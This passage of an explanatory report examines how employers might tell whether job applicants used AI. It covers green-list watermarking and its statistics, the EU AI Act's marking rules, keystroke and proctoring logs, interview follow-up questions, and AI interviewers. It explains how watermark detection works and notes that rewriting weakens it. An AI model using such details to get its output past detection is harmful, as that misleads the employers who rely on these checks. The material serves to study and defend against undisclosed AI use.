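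The sentences of one essay depend on each other because they share a topic and a writer. The proof also covers such samples, but the detector needs more of them.

### Short answers, essays and portfolios

Short coding answers are poorly suited to this approach, because the language's syntax determines most of each answer and the employer can't ask for a hundred more. An employer with archived answers can measure part of the overlap between human and model answers. Suppose that, after formatting, 30% of the human answers to a question are the same program, and that models also produce this program in half of their attempts. Flagging it would mean accusing 30% of honest candidates. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate therefore has to let nearly all copies of it through, and can catch little more than half of the models' answers, even if it identifies all the others correctly.

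Pangram's results suggest that a long essay that a model wrote from scratch is much easier to detect. Detection gets harder if the model only polished the applicant's draft, because the text then overlaps more with human writing.

A whole portfolio offers the most text, but the reply by Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't fit it well. Their human samples come from many people, whereas a single applicant wrote every honest piece in a portfolio. The 40% in the example is an average across people, so an applicant who happens to end 60% of their answers with a summary looks just like a model. A hundred answers would only raise the detector's confidence score for the wrong answer, because more work from the same person averages out chance variation but not style. The applicant may also have written some pieces and generated others, so a test that assumes a single source for the whole portfolio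 could flag the honest pieces or miss the generated ones.

### How a green-list watermark works

A watermark raises TV on purpose. The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It changes how the model picks each token:

1. A random-number generator takes the preceding token, or several of them, as its starting point.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, γ, which is one half in the examples below.
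3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which makes the model more likely to choose one.
4. The model chooses its token, and the generator draws up new lists for the next position.

The model can still use a red word that fits much better than any green one, so the text reads normally. To check a text, the provider recomputes the lists from the text itself and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require running the model, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. Someone writing without the lists will hit a green token about half the time by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

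z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds chance. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and 130 are green, when chance would give 100. Then z = 30 / √50, or about 4.2. At the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, the test wrongly flags about three human texts in 100,000.

A watermark detector's false-positive rate can be calculated mathematically, while an ordinary detector's rate depends on how closely the new writing resembles its training data. However, the watermark calculation assumes that each token is an independent random trial, which isn't true when a text repeats a phrase, because the same random values repeat with it.

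Watermarks are still hard to detect in short texts. An 80-token answer with the same 65% share of green tokens would have 52 of them and a z-score of only 2.7.

### Watermarking code

Adding δ to a token's score makes little difference when one token already has nearly all the probability. Such positions have low *entropy*, and they are common in code because its syntax determines many of the tokens.

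Suppose a program also has 200 tokens, but the watermark can steer only 40 of them. Of the other 160, about 80 will be green by chance. If the watermark makes 32 of the 40 green, the total is 112 and z is 12 / √50, or about 1.7. Human code would score that high about 5% of the time, so the provider couldn't reasonably treat it as a match. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) describes the same problem, in which the test misclassifies watermarked code as human work.

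One remedy is to ignore the tokens that the watermark can't affect. SWEET, the method in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), marks and counts only high-entropy tokens. In the example, this leaves 32 green tokens out of 40, and z rises to 3.8. The entropy-based method gives each token a weight, so that predictable ones count for little. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) uses a list of cue tokens that tend to come just before high-entropy ones, and marks only what follows a cue.

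None of these methods can increase the number of real choices in a program. The theoretical scheme in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, but it also needs tokens with enough entropy. In a function like `first_unique`, the writer might have a real choice at ten tokens. If eight of those were green, z would be only 1.9, even if the detector ignored all the other tokens. In a 300-token answer with 60 such choices, 48 of them green, z would be 4.6. A watermark could therefore work on longer test answers if coding assistants put one in their code.

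### Watermarks in use in 2026

Watermarked text is now common, largely because of European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put a detectable, machine-readable mark in AI-generated text. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the timetable in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many answers on application forms are shorter than that.

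The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 exempt source code from the marking duty, and the exemption can extend to comments that form an integral part of the code. Comments would otherwise have been the easiest part to mark, because a model has the most freedom in wording them.

Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched since 2 August, wherever it offers them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). IT-Online reports that the watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SynthID for text in the Gemini app in May 2024. Developers had trouble finding out whether it also covered text their own software requests from Gemini. In the Google forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the first person to reply wrote that it didn't, then checked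 with colleagues and wrote that it did.

OpenAI had a text watermark ready in 2024 but did not release it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* gives as one reason that almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. ChatGPT still had no text watermark in late August 2026, according to the newsletter God of Prompt, but that is a weak source, and the December deadline may have changed that.

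Watermarking also covers some coding assistants. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* lists Claude Code among the marked products, and the correction on Google's forum extends to Google's coding tool, Antigravity. But these assistants write explanations and documentation as well as code, and it is unclear whether either company marks the code itself. An employer should assume that submitted code has no usable watermark.

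Employers mostly can't check prose either. A later answer in the Google forum thread confirms that no public tool can check text from Google's hosted models. Google's detection portal accepts only images, video and audio, and the free SynthID text detector works only for people who run their own models with their own keys. Anthropic gives access to its detector to groups such as regulators, news organisations, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. The European Commission's code allows providers to restrict text detectors to verified expert users with a legitimate need, and its examples of such users don't include employers. Freshfields notes that providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, but this doesn't oblige them to give recruiters access.

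An employer who did get access would still have to interpret the result carefully. Axios reports that text can carry Claude's mark even if a person wrote it and used Claude only to proofread or translate it. A non-native speaker who had their grammar corrected could get the same result as someone who submitted a fully generated answer. According to InfoQ (2026), the watermark contains no customer identity, so it can't show whose account produced the text. A missing mark is even weaker evidence, because the applicant may have used a model without a watermark, the answer may be too short for a mark to be detected, and rewriting weakens any watermark.

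## Keystrokes, pasting, timing and proctoring

When an employer cannot tell from a finished answer who wrote it, they can look at how the candidate produced it. Testing platforms can log a candidate's typing, and some also film the candidate. A log can give good evidence that text came from somewhere else, but it rarely shows where, because copying from a chatbot can leave the same trace as copying from a friend or a textbook.

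### What a platform can record

*I never knew what Provena did* (2026) describes Provena, a tool that instructors added to the code editor in a university programming course. It logs each keystroke, so an instructor can replay how a student wrote a program. It distinguishes typed text from text that the student pasted or the editor inserted, and measures how fast the student typed and how strictly they worked from top to bottom. Hiring platforms can record more. CodeSignal films the candidate and the screen, records sound and checks a government ID. Codility's *Detecting AI Cheating* also mentions tracking changes of network and device.

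| Record | What it bears on | Innocent explanations for a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time between keystrokes | Composing or copying; whether the same person typed two answers | Planning on paper, nerves, an injured hand |
| Deletions and insertions | Whether the answer took shape on the screen | An easy question that the candidate has practised |
| Pastes | Whether text came from outside the editor | Reusing one's own code, or drafting in a familiar editor |
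| Long pauses | Whether the candidate consulted something | Thinking, sketching, answering the door |
| Runs of the code | Whether the candidate found and fixed mistakes | Testing the program elsewhere, or making no mistakes |
| Changes of window | Whether the candidate opened another program | Permitted documentation, a pop-up notification |
| Changes of device or network | Whether someone else took over | Failed Wi-Fi |
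| Camera and microphone | Whether a person or second device was helping | Looking away to think, a flatmate, software that reads the screen aloud |
| Screen recording | Which programs the candidate used | An AI summary that a search engine showed unasked |

Employers also need to know how the platform defines each event. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), a "paste" is any edit that inserts more than two characters, which includes accepting a suggestion from the editor. The analysis also discards gaps of over five minutes because the student had probably stopped working, but in a hiring test those gaps might be the most interesting part of the log.

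### A 20-minute coding answer

Suppose two candidates submit the same 30-line program, 900 characters long, and it passes every hidden test. One wrote it. The other retyped a chatbot's answer from a phone. Their logs might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Composing | Retyping |
|---|---|---|
| Main stretch of typing | Minutes 3 to 17, in bursts | Minutes 6 to 11, at an even pace |
| Characters typed | 1,400 | 930 |
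| Characters deleted | 500 | 30 |
| Order of writing | Returns to add a missing case | Top to bottom |
| Runs of the code | 7, the first 4 with errors | 1, which passes |
| Changes of window | 3, to read documentation | 0 |

The first candidate pauses before decisions, such as what the loop should check, and deletes whole lines that turn out to be wrong, while the second mostly deletes typos. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (2026) lists similar warning signs: sudden jumps in length from pasting, few edits before a correct solution, very linear development and unusually regular timing.

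Two simple alerts would fail here. Counting window changes would make the honest candidate look worse, because the platform can't detect use of the phone. An alert for typing speed would flag neither candidate if it used the threshold set by Codio, which sells software for programming courses. Codio considers a submission likely to be plagiarised if the student inserted or deleted more than four characters a second. Over the full 20 minutes, the first candidate averages 1.6 and the second 0.8, and the second reaches only 3.2 while retyping.

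Lowering the threshold would flag honest people. Four characters a second is about 48 words a minute, and *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) cites a study in which 168,000 people averaged 52 words a minute. A platform that measured speed only during bursts of typing would flag many ordinary typists.

An honest candidate who has practised the problem could also produce a log much like the right-hand column. In *PasteTrace*, McDonald, Robertson and Peruma (2025) found several ambiguous logs among just 24 submissions from two programming courses. The study expressly allowed students to copy. One student pasted a large block from another project on the same machine, then spent about eight hours improving it, which the researchers judged legitimate. Another pasted in a whole program and blamed a bug that had stopped the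 editor from saving, so no typing history remained. A third log had no large paste from outside but showed code written in a linear order, because the student had followed a YouTube video. The researchers could not decide one case.

### Keystroke studies of prose

Condrey's study, the largest recent one, uses essays by 4,971 writers. Condrey assumes that people pause longer before difficult words when composing, while their speed when copying depends mostly on how fast their fingers can move. The study measures this with a rank correlation between the difficulty of each piece of text and the length of the pause before it. A value of 1 would mean that the longest pauses always came before the hardest text, and 0 would mean that there was no relation. Typical values are 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for retyping, but these come partly from different datasets, so differences between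 the tasks may explain some of the gap.

A simple classifier using seven timing features, including the average, the variability and a proxy for this correlation, had an AUROC of 0.83 on writers it had not trained on. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 16% of copied essays at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The labels are a bigger problem. The honest examples came from a collection that Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025), in *The KLiCKe corpus*, describe as argumentative texts written by adults in the United States. The other examples were four "attack" conditions, ranging from plain pasting to more elaborate deception. Condrey does not explain how those logs were produced, but they did not come from people caught using a model. Condrey also works for a company, Writerslogic, and is proposing the method for practical use.

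Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, studied a situation closer to the one employers face. Participants answered questions unaided in one session and used ChatGPT in a second, with pasting disabled. In the second session, 34 people retyped ChatGPT's text and 90 others paraphrased it. The best detector reached an F1 of 91% for retyping and 87% for paraphrasing. In the paraphrasing test, it mislabelled about 17% of the unaided writing and about 17% of the paraphrased writing, which is far too much error to justify rejecting applicants. Everyone did the unaided session first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference in typing between sessions.

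Employers would be testing people whose typing the detector hasn't seen before, and results for such writers vary widely. An earlier study, *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (Kundu, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), combined data from 40 students with two older collections and got 64% to 67% accuracy on new writers, with both error rates around 40%. Mehta and colleagues later reported an F1 of 97% on new writers with a different kind of classifier. But about three-quarters of the people in that combined data had never used a language model, and for the copying condition they had retyped a speech by Steve Jobs or their own earlier writing. Condrey cites the 97% as a result for retyped AI text, but the figure for that was 91%.

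A detector trained only on the two older collections did much worse on the ChatGPT data. One of its error rates was 95% and the other 1%, so it gave nearly everyone the same label, yet its F1 score was 72%. The paper defines the two error rates in contradictory ways, so it is unclear whether the detector flagged almost every honest writer or missed almost all the copying.

Hao and Fauss (2024), researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English exam, report better results in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age*. Keystroke classifiers separated copied from original writing with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and over 90% in a large-scale assessment. A testing company with thousands of logs from the same kind of task is much better placed to build such a classifier than an employer with 200 applicants. Hao and Fauss do not give either classifier's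 false-positive rate.

### Does this work for code?

These keystroke results are all for prose, and both Kundu and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues say their data may not represent programming. Code editors close brackets, indent lines and complete names, so many characters appear without a keystroke. Coding answers are also short. Two of the detectors that Mehta and colleagues tested work on stretches of 1,000 keystrokes, and the candidate who retyped the 30-line program would need fewer than that.

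Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, tested whether a program was consistent with a particular student's earlier work. The average AUROC was 0.556 using features of the finished code alone, and rose to 0.752 when features of the process, visible in the project's repository, were added. However, an employer rarely has an applicant's earlier work to compare. Horváth recommends using such models only to support an instructor's decision, not as proof of authorship.

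*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) followed a programming task across 721 student enrolments. Between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, the total amount of code students changed between submissions grew almost tenfold, while their performance did not improve. One would expect this if many students were pasting in a model's rewrites, but these totals don't show which students did so.

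An employer could run a small trial by asking staff to solve one test question unaided and retype a model's answer to another, with half retyping first. If the platform can't tell the two kinds of log apart, it is unlikely to do better with applicants. If it can, that is weaker evidence that it will work on applicants, because they can forge their logs.

### What the proctoring figures mean

CodeSignal flagged 35% of proctored assessments in 2025. These flags are not confirmed cases of cheating, though the company describes entry-level hiring as having a "40% cheating and fraud attempt rate". The company says AI systems and people review each recording before it accepts or rejects the result, but it does not say how many flagged results it rejected or how many of those candidates had cheated.

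False positives add up across warning signs, as they do across short answers. If a platform checks for eight independent warning signs and each appears in 3% of honest sessions, about 22% of honest candidates will trigger at least one. An employer should therefore ask the vendor what counts as a flag, what share of flags reviewers uphold, and how they decide. Codility acknowledges that pastes and window changes don't give the full picture on their own, and also shows employers how the code developed.

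CodeSignal reports a larger rise in scores without proctoring, but nobody assigned the employers or the candidates at random. Some people who planned to cheat may have abandoned a proctored test, as the employer wants, but good candidates with other offers may also refuse to be filmed at home. Suppose that 10% of candidates start refusing, and that they would have scored 20% higher than everyone else. The average score would fall by about 2%, which would look like prevented cheating even though the employer had only lost strong applicants. CodeSignal also does not say whether its averages include the results it rejected. If cheats score well, leaving those results out would lower the proctored average.

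A fair comparison would randomly assign applicants to a supervised or unsupervised version of the test and count everyone invited, including those who drop out. A smaller employer could give its best unsupervised candidates a short supervised retest. Their scores will normally fall somewhat because top scorers on any test were partly lucky, so only a large drop deserves attention.

AI and analytics cannot completely replace human proctors in high-stakes tests, now or in the near future, according to Hao and Fauss, who develop these methods. A second camera reduces blind spots, but it costs more and burdens test takers.

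### Privacy, disability and candidates' reactions

Typing patterns can identify a person. In one ETS study that Hao and Fauss describe, a classifier judged whether two essays came from the same typist, using 3,110 pairs by people who had taken the test twice and 3,110 pairs by different people. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it wrongly matched 4.7% of the different-person pairs and failed to match 4.7% of the same-person pairs. This is much worse than a fingerprint, at around 0.2%, but good enough to help catch someone who sits a test for a friend. A platform that keeps its logs might also be able to recognise the same applicant at another company.

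A full keystroke log also contains everything the candidate typed and then deleted. Condrey proposes recording keystroke timing but not which keys are pressed, rounding the times to 5 milliseconds, and deleting the raw data after a decision. These limits are sensible, but Condrey has not yet tested the estimate of how well rounding protects identity.

Condrey also argues that consent must be voluntary and that students should not lose marks for refusing. In the course that used Provena, 10% of each homework grade depended on the tool collecting logs, and some students called this a "keystroke requirement". The study's title, *I never knew what Provena did*, suggests that the purpose of the logs remained unclear. Job applicants have even less freedom to refuse if the employer can interview someone else instead.

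The warning signs can be wrong for disabled candidates. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, which may look like a paste. People who type by eye movement or with a switch produce delays that depend on the device, and a screen reader or braille display also changes typing rhythm. Condrey lists motor impairments, age and stress as further sources of error. Writing in a second language may cause the opposite mistake, because extra pauses at difficult words can make copying look like composing.

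Condrey cites research on large writing assessments in which errors differed little between demographic groups, with a small difference by gender. That is encouraging, but Condrey's own data do not cover people who use assistive technology, so it remains unclear whether the same holds for them. An employer should also test a threshold set for English before using it with another writing system. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) notes that earlier studies of this kind covered only English.

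Anxiety slows typing and alters how people edit, so a candidate made anxious by the camera may produce a more unusual keystroke log as well as a worse answer. Before the test starts, an employer should tell candidates what the platform records, who will look at it and when it will be deleted. The employer should also offer an alternative, such as a live session without keystroke analysis, to anyone who asks, so that candidates don't have to disclose a disability to get it.

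## Interviews as a check on authorship

By asking about the submitted code, an interviewer can often find out in a few minutes whether the candidate understands it. A typing log can't show this, though it may suggest that the code came from somewhere else. The candidate's replies still don't establish who wrote the code, and in a remote interview a model may be supplying them too.

### Questions about submitted code

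An interviewer can ask why the candidate made a particular choice and what a small change would do, then have the candidate change the program on the spot. A candidate can easily get a general description of the code from a model and memorise it, but reasons, predictions and changes are harder to prepare because the candidate doesn't know which lines the interviewer will pick. The interviewer can check a prediction by running the program.

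Take `first_unique` from the section on detecting code:

```python
from collections import Counter

def first_unique(s):
    counts = Counter(s)
    for c in s:
        if counts[c] == 1:
            return c
```

| Request | Response that shows understanding | Response that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Why loop over `s` and not `counts`? | "I want the first one in the string, so I follow the string. `counts` would work too, because current Python keeps its entries in order." | "`Counter` is the most efficient way to count characters." |
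| What does it return for `aabb`? | "Nothing passes the test, so the loop ends and Python returns `None`." | "The first letter, `a`." |
| What if `== 1` became `<= 1`? | "No difference. Every character in `s` occurs at least once." | "It would find more characters." |
| Make it ignore capitals, but return the character as typed. | Counts `s.lower()`, looks up `counts[c.lower()]`, and checks that `SWISS` gives `W`. | Adds `s = s.lower()` at the top and doesn't notice that `SWISS` now gives `w`. |

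The remark about efficiency would fit any program that uses `Counter`, so it doesn't show that the candidate has thought about this one. But a single wrong answer is weak evidence, because many good programmers would hesitate over `aabb` with someone watching. The interviewer should therefore let the candidate run the program. If the candidate expected an empty string but can work out why the result is `None`, they have understood the function.

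These questions test understanding, not authorship. A candidate who generated the function and studied it for ten minutes could give every response in the middle column, while someone who wrote it a month ago might have forgotten the details. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from before generative AI in which about a third of introductory students struggled to explain their own programs, which had passed the automated tests. A poor explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt that the test score reflects skill, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote the code.

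### An AI examiner for a whole class

Sarne and his co-authors built a system that automatically questions students about their code, and used it in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in spring 2026. It examined 247 students in 546 sittings over three exercises. Students could use AI to write their programs. Each exam had three questions and a 16-minute limit, and students typed their answers.

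Before each exercise, the system drafted topics from the assignment, such as whether a program checks that a new process has started. Staff removed about 15% of them, including any that students could answer from the instructions alone. During the exam, software without a language model selected a few topics. The examiner, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, chose one and turned it into a question about specific lines of the student's code. It scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more made the next question harder, and 2.5 or less made it easier.

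One student, for example, had left the function that handles signals (short messages from the operating system) empty and printed the results elsewhere. The examiner asked why the function didn't do the printing itself. The student replied that this made it possible to keep track of the signals and was easier to maintain. The answer earned a 3 because its reasons were sensible but left out the main one, that printing inside such a function is unsafe.

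After the exam, a second AI agent graded the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without the transcript. The transcript counted for 75% of the final grade.

The transcript score (called the "oral" score, although students typed) correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades across their degree. The quality score for the same code had no detectable relation to either the oral score or degree grades. On one exercise, 99% of the students who took the exam had scored at least 90 on the automated tests, yet their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93.

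It is less certain whether the system separated them correctly, because no human examiner graded the same students. Sarne and colleagues had the system regrade 50 transcripts five times each, and 241 of the 250 new scores fell within 5 points of the original. This shows that the grading was consistent, but not that it was accurate. Sarne and colleagues also describe an AI oral exam at New York University in which the models graded more strictly than human evaluators. At Bar-Ilan, longer answers got higher scores, so the system may partly have rewarded fluent writing. But adjusting for length lowered the scores' correlation with degree grades only from 0.42 to 0.35.

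A single exam is also an unreliable measurement. The correlation between a student's scores on two exercises was only 0.31, partly because students may have understood one program better than the other. Short oral exams by human staff in another course had a similar correlation of 0.34. An employer who questions a candidate once about one program should expect similar uncertainty, whoever asks the questions.

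The system graded 461 pieces of work. Students filed 23 appeals, and staff upheld 16 of them at least in part, including all five against the oral score. The worst failure was in the code review, which took points off 148 of 216 submissions on the last exercise for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. Time also ran out in 47 of the 461 exams, nearly always while the student was typing the final answer.

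The model cost at most $1.37 per sitting. A teaching assistant spent about 80 hours building the system and 40 hours running it, while human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the questioning alone. An employer with 20 finalists would save little time, since a person could hold 20 such conversations in less than six hours.

The system also recorded whether students spoke about their code as its author would, but this never affected the grade. Two cases show why. The same pattern repeated across four files made one student's code look strongly machine-generated, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Another student could not explain a `break` statement, which ends a loop, and insisted that the loop kept running, then asked for a different question, saying they had not written that line. The system gave this student a fairly generous 69 and referred the case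 to staff.

All this took place on locked-down computers in a room with cameras. The results are weak evidence about an exam taken at home, where a candidate could give the questions to another model.

### Do interviewers notice?

The interview-practice company interviewing.io ran the best-known test of interviews as a check on authorship, a test now mostly of historical interest. Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* describes the experiment, and Business Today's *ChatGPT is so good that tech interviewers can't tell* covered it in February 2024. The company told experienced engineers to rely on ChatGPT in practice interviews. The interviewers thought the study was about how predictable their decisions were.

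The engineers passed 8 of 11 interviews with questions copied from LeetCode, a site of practice problems, and 6 of 9 with altered versions, but only 3 of 12 with original questions. The platform's usual pass rate was 53%. Mroczka calls the result for copied questions significantly better than that, but if the true pass rate were 53%, 8 or more passes out of 11 would still happen by chance about one time in six. The usual rate also comes mostly from LeetCode-style interviews, so it is unclear how well honest candidates would have done on the original questions.

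No interviewer reported suspecting cheating, although the survey gave them several chances to do so afterwards. When candidates failed because they didn't understand ChatGPT's answer, interviewers blamed a lack of practice. That mistake matters little to an employer, since the candidate fails either way. Passing a candidate who cheated is the more serious mistake, and 72% of the interviewers were confident in their decisions.

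The interviews had no video, the candidates had no job at stake, and nobody had told the interviewers to look for cheating. The models have also improved a great deal since then, so an employer can no longer expect an original question to be too hard for them. No comparable controlled test with current models seems to have been published.

More recent evidence comes from a survey of 63 interviewers who also work with interviewing.io, reported in *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025). Of those at large technology companies, 81% had suspected a candidate of secretly using AI and 31% had caught one. As in the recruiter surveys above, an interviewer needed only one such case to be counted. The gap between the two figures could mean that many suspicions were wrong or that interviewers could not confirm them.

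Candidates can now get AI-generated answers during an interview without typing the questions into a chatbot. For *AI“枪手”潜入招聘考场，怎么破？* (2026), the Chinese newspaper reporters 罗, 王 and colleagues tried products that transcribe an interviewer's question and show the candidate a generated answer. The answers began to appear about three seconds after the question ended. In a survey they cite, 37.8% of more than 800 Chinese employers thought that AI cheating had increased. These findings are evidence that the tools work and that employers are worried, but they don't show how many candidates use the tools.

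### Delay, gaze and phrasing

Interviewers commonly look for a pause before each answer, eyes that drift to one side, and speech that sounds written. All of these signs also have ordinary causes, and their error rates are unknown.

A three-second pause before an answer could come from an AI tool, a slow connection, or a candidate who is thinking or translating. A pause before every question, including "Where do you work now?", is odder than one before a hard question, but nerves can cause that too.

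A candidate who glances away during a video interview isn't necessarily reading AI-generated answers. One interviewer quoted by Chinese reporters complained that students kept glancing sideways, but people often look away to think, and they may have notes or a second screen. On many computers, candidates also appear to look away when they look at the interviewer's face on the screen. Some autistic or visually impaired candidates make little eye contact in any interview.

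Phrasing is not a reliable sign of AI use either. The generated answers that 罗 and colleagues saw mostly began with a summary, listed several points and ended with another summary. Coached candidates often speak that way too, and people working in a second language may have memorised whole passages.

Follow-up questions are more useful than watching for signs of AI use, because they can reveal something about a candidate's skill even if the suspicion is wrong. Interviewers in Orosz's survey ask what a line of code does and what would happen without it. Some of their other tactics are less convincing. One is to repeat a question later, on the theory that a model will answer differently the second time. But honest people also rephrase and correct themselves, and a candidate with a tool can remember the first answer. Another is to ask questions too quickly for anyone to type them, which no longer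 works against tools that transcribe speech and is hard on slow speakers.

Candidates can also use an AI tool to answer follow-up questions, especially if the tool has the code. Detailed questions make it harder for them to keep up, but only controlling the setting, such as by interviewing in person, prevents them from using the tool.

### How AI interviewers ask and score

An AI interviewer that talks to candidates combines three programs. Speech recognition turns the candidate's words into text, a language model generates the next question or reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the model followed the same guide as the human recruiters, which listed required topics and allowed follow-up questions.

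Some AI interviewers also score the candidate. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studies one from the recruitment platform micro1. The interviewer produces a list of skills from the job description and asks an opening question about each. It then asks follow-up questions to test how well the candidate understands the skill and can apply it. Technical candidates also do a short coding task. Afterwards, a model uses the transcript and the code to rate each skill as "not familiar", "junior", "mid-level" or "senior", and the system adds an overall score out of 100.

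An independent developer checked 180 of these ratings and agreed with 96% of them. But the developer judged only whether the candidate had shown any familiarity with the skill, which is much easier than telling a junior programmer from a senior one.

### Do AI interviews select good candidates?

The strongest evidence comes from Jabarian and Henkel, whose applicants were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The 12% rise in job offers mentioned earlier was from 8.70% of applicants to 9.73%, or about one more offer per hundred people. The share of applicants who were still in the job after a month rose by 17%. Much of that increase came from the extra offers, since the rise was only 6% among applicants who accepted an offer. Jabarian and Henkel's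 latest abstract also reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

So the firm hired more people without getting worse ones. About half of its recruiters had predicted worse retention, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. However, technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to software. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* adds that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews.

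The experiments by Aka and colleagues concern junior technical jobs. In one, 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports when choosing whom to shortlist. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen each one. Of the finalists whose recruiters had seen the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The standard error on that 17-point gap is 8.5 points, so the true benefit could be from almost nothing to about 34 points.

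The other experiment added the AI interview to the hiring process for a job with 34,493 applicants. Judging by the published percentages, 19 of 35 finalists passed, compared with 12 of 35 in the ordinary process. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Three-quarters of the invited applicants never completed the AI interview, so the finalists who did may also have been more motivated. Two members of the research team work for micro1. The team had no data on how anyone later performed in the job.

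Avery and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded interviews for US technology jobs. The AI scores predicted applicants' employment and seniority 12 months later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. But those outcomes partly reflect how well people do in other employers' interviews, not just how well they work. Requiring a recorded interview also cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview, and the recorded format deterred some of the best-qualified people.

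### How candidates behave with an AI assessor

Candidates may present themselves differently when they think software will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition.

In one study, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI one. In another study, people competing for a place in a research pool ranked their own qualities, and they also put analytical qualities higher when the assessor was an algorithm, though the effect was small.

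Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer required a rating above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only when an AI assessed them. That probably overstates the effect, because some people's ratings would rise above 6 just from answering a little differently the second time. In addition, most participants were online research volunteers who filled in scales or rankings, not applicants in an interview.

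The cause seems to be a belief that AI values analysis above all. When participants were first asked to write down why an algorithm might also consider emotion and intuition, the effect reversed. Telling them that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. In an article for managers, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, the same researchers advise employers to explain exactly what the AI assesses.

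In *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, Melancon (2026) describes a study led by the University of Georgia, *From Opacity to Transparency*, in which hundreds of online job seekers recorded video answers. They admitted to considerably more exaggeration and invention when they expected an AI to evaluate them, and their videos showed the same pattern. The AI tool scored people who exaggerated as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores.

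Explaining the process helped here too. When the researchers told candidates which features the AI would examine and which qualities it would rate, the candidates behaved as authentically as those who expected a human to assess them. Employers often fear that such openness will help people game the test, and it may do so with other tests.

These findings don't mean that every AI interview encourages lying. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* tested several designs on real applicants and found that they could raise or lower deceptive self-presentation. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* describes people's accuracy in detecting deception as limited.

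Some candidates also try to guess what the software rewards. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), nine interviewees and 41 Reddit users described deliberately using certain keywords. One Reddit user said that such interviews are "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". This makes phrasing an even poorer sign of model use, because candidates who aren't using a model may still try to sound like one if they expect an AI to score their answers.

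### When a model supplies the answers

The three hiring experiments are evidence that AI interviews can select well, but they don't show whether the interviews resist cheating, because none of them varied whether applicants had a model's help. If some applicants did use models, the interviews were still useful at that level of use. But Avery and colleagues began recruiting in April 2024, and their result may not hold if many more candidates use real-time tools.

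The final interview in the experiments by Aka and colleagues can't settle the matter either. A candidate who secretly used a model in both interviews might pass both, which would make the AI interview look like a good predictor. Retention and productivity are better checks, but the evidence comes from customer service jobs, where poor spoken communication may be harder to hide than a programmer's weak technical knowledge.

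The Georgia result gives some reason for concern, because a tool that can't tell real experience from invented experience may not recognise an AI-generated account. But the study tested exaggeration, not generated answers, and its recorded interviews had no follow-up questions. An interviewing tool that adapts its questions might do better.

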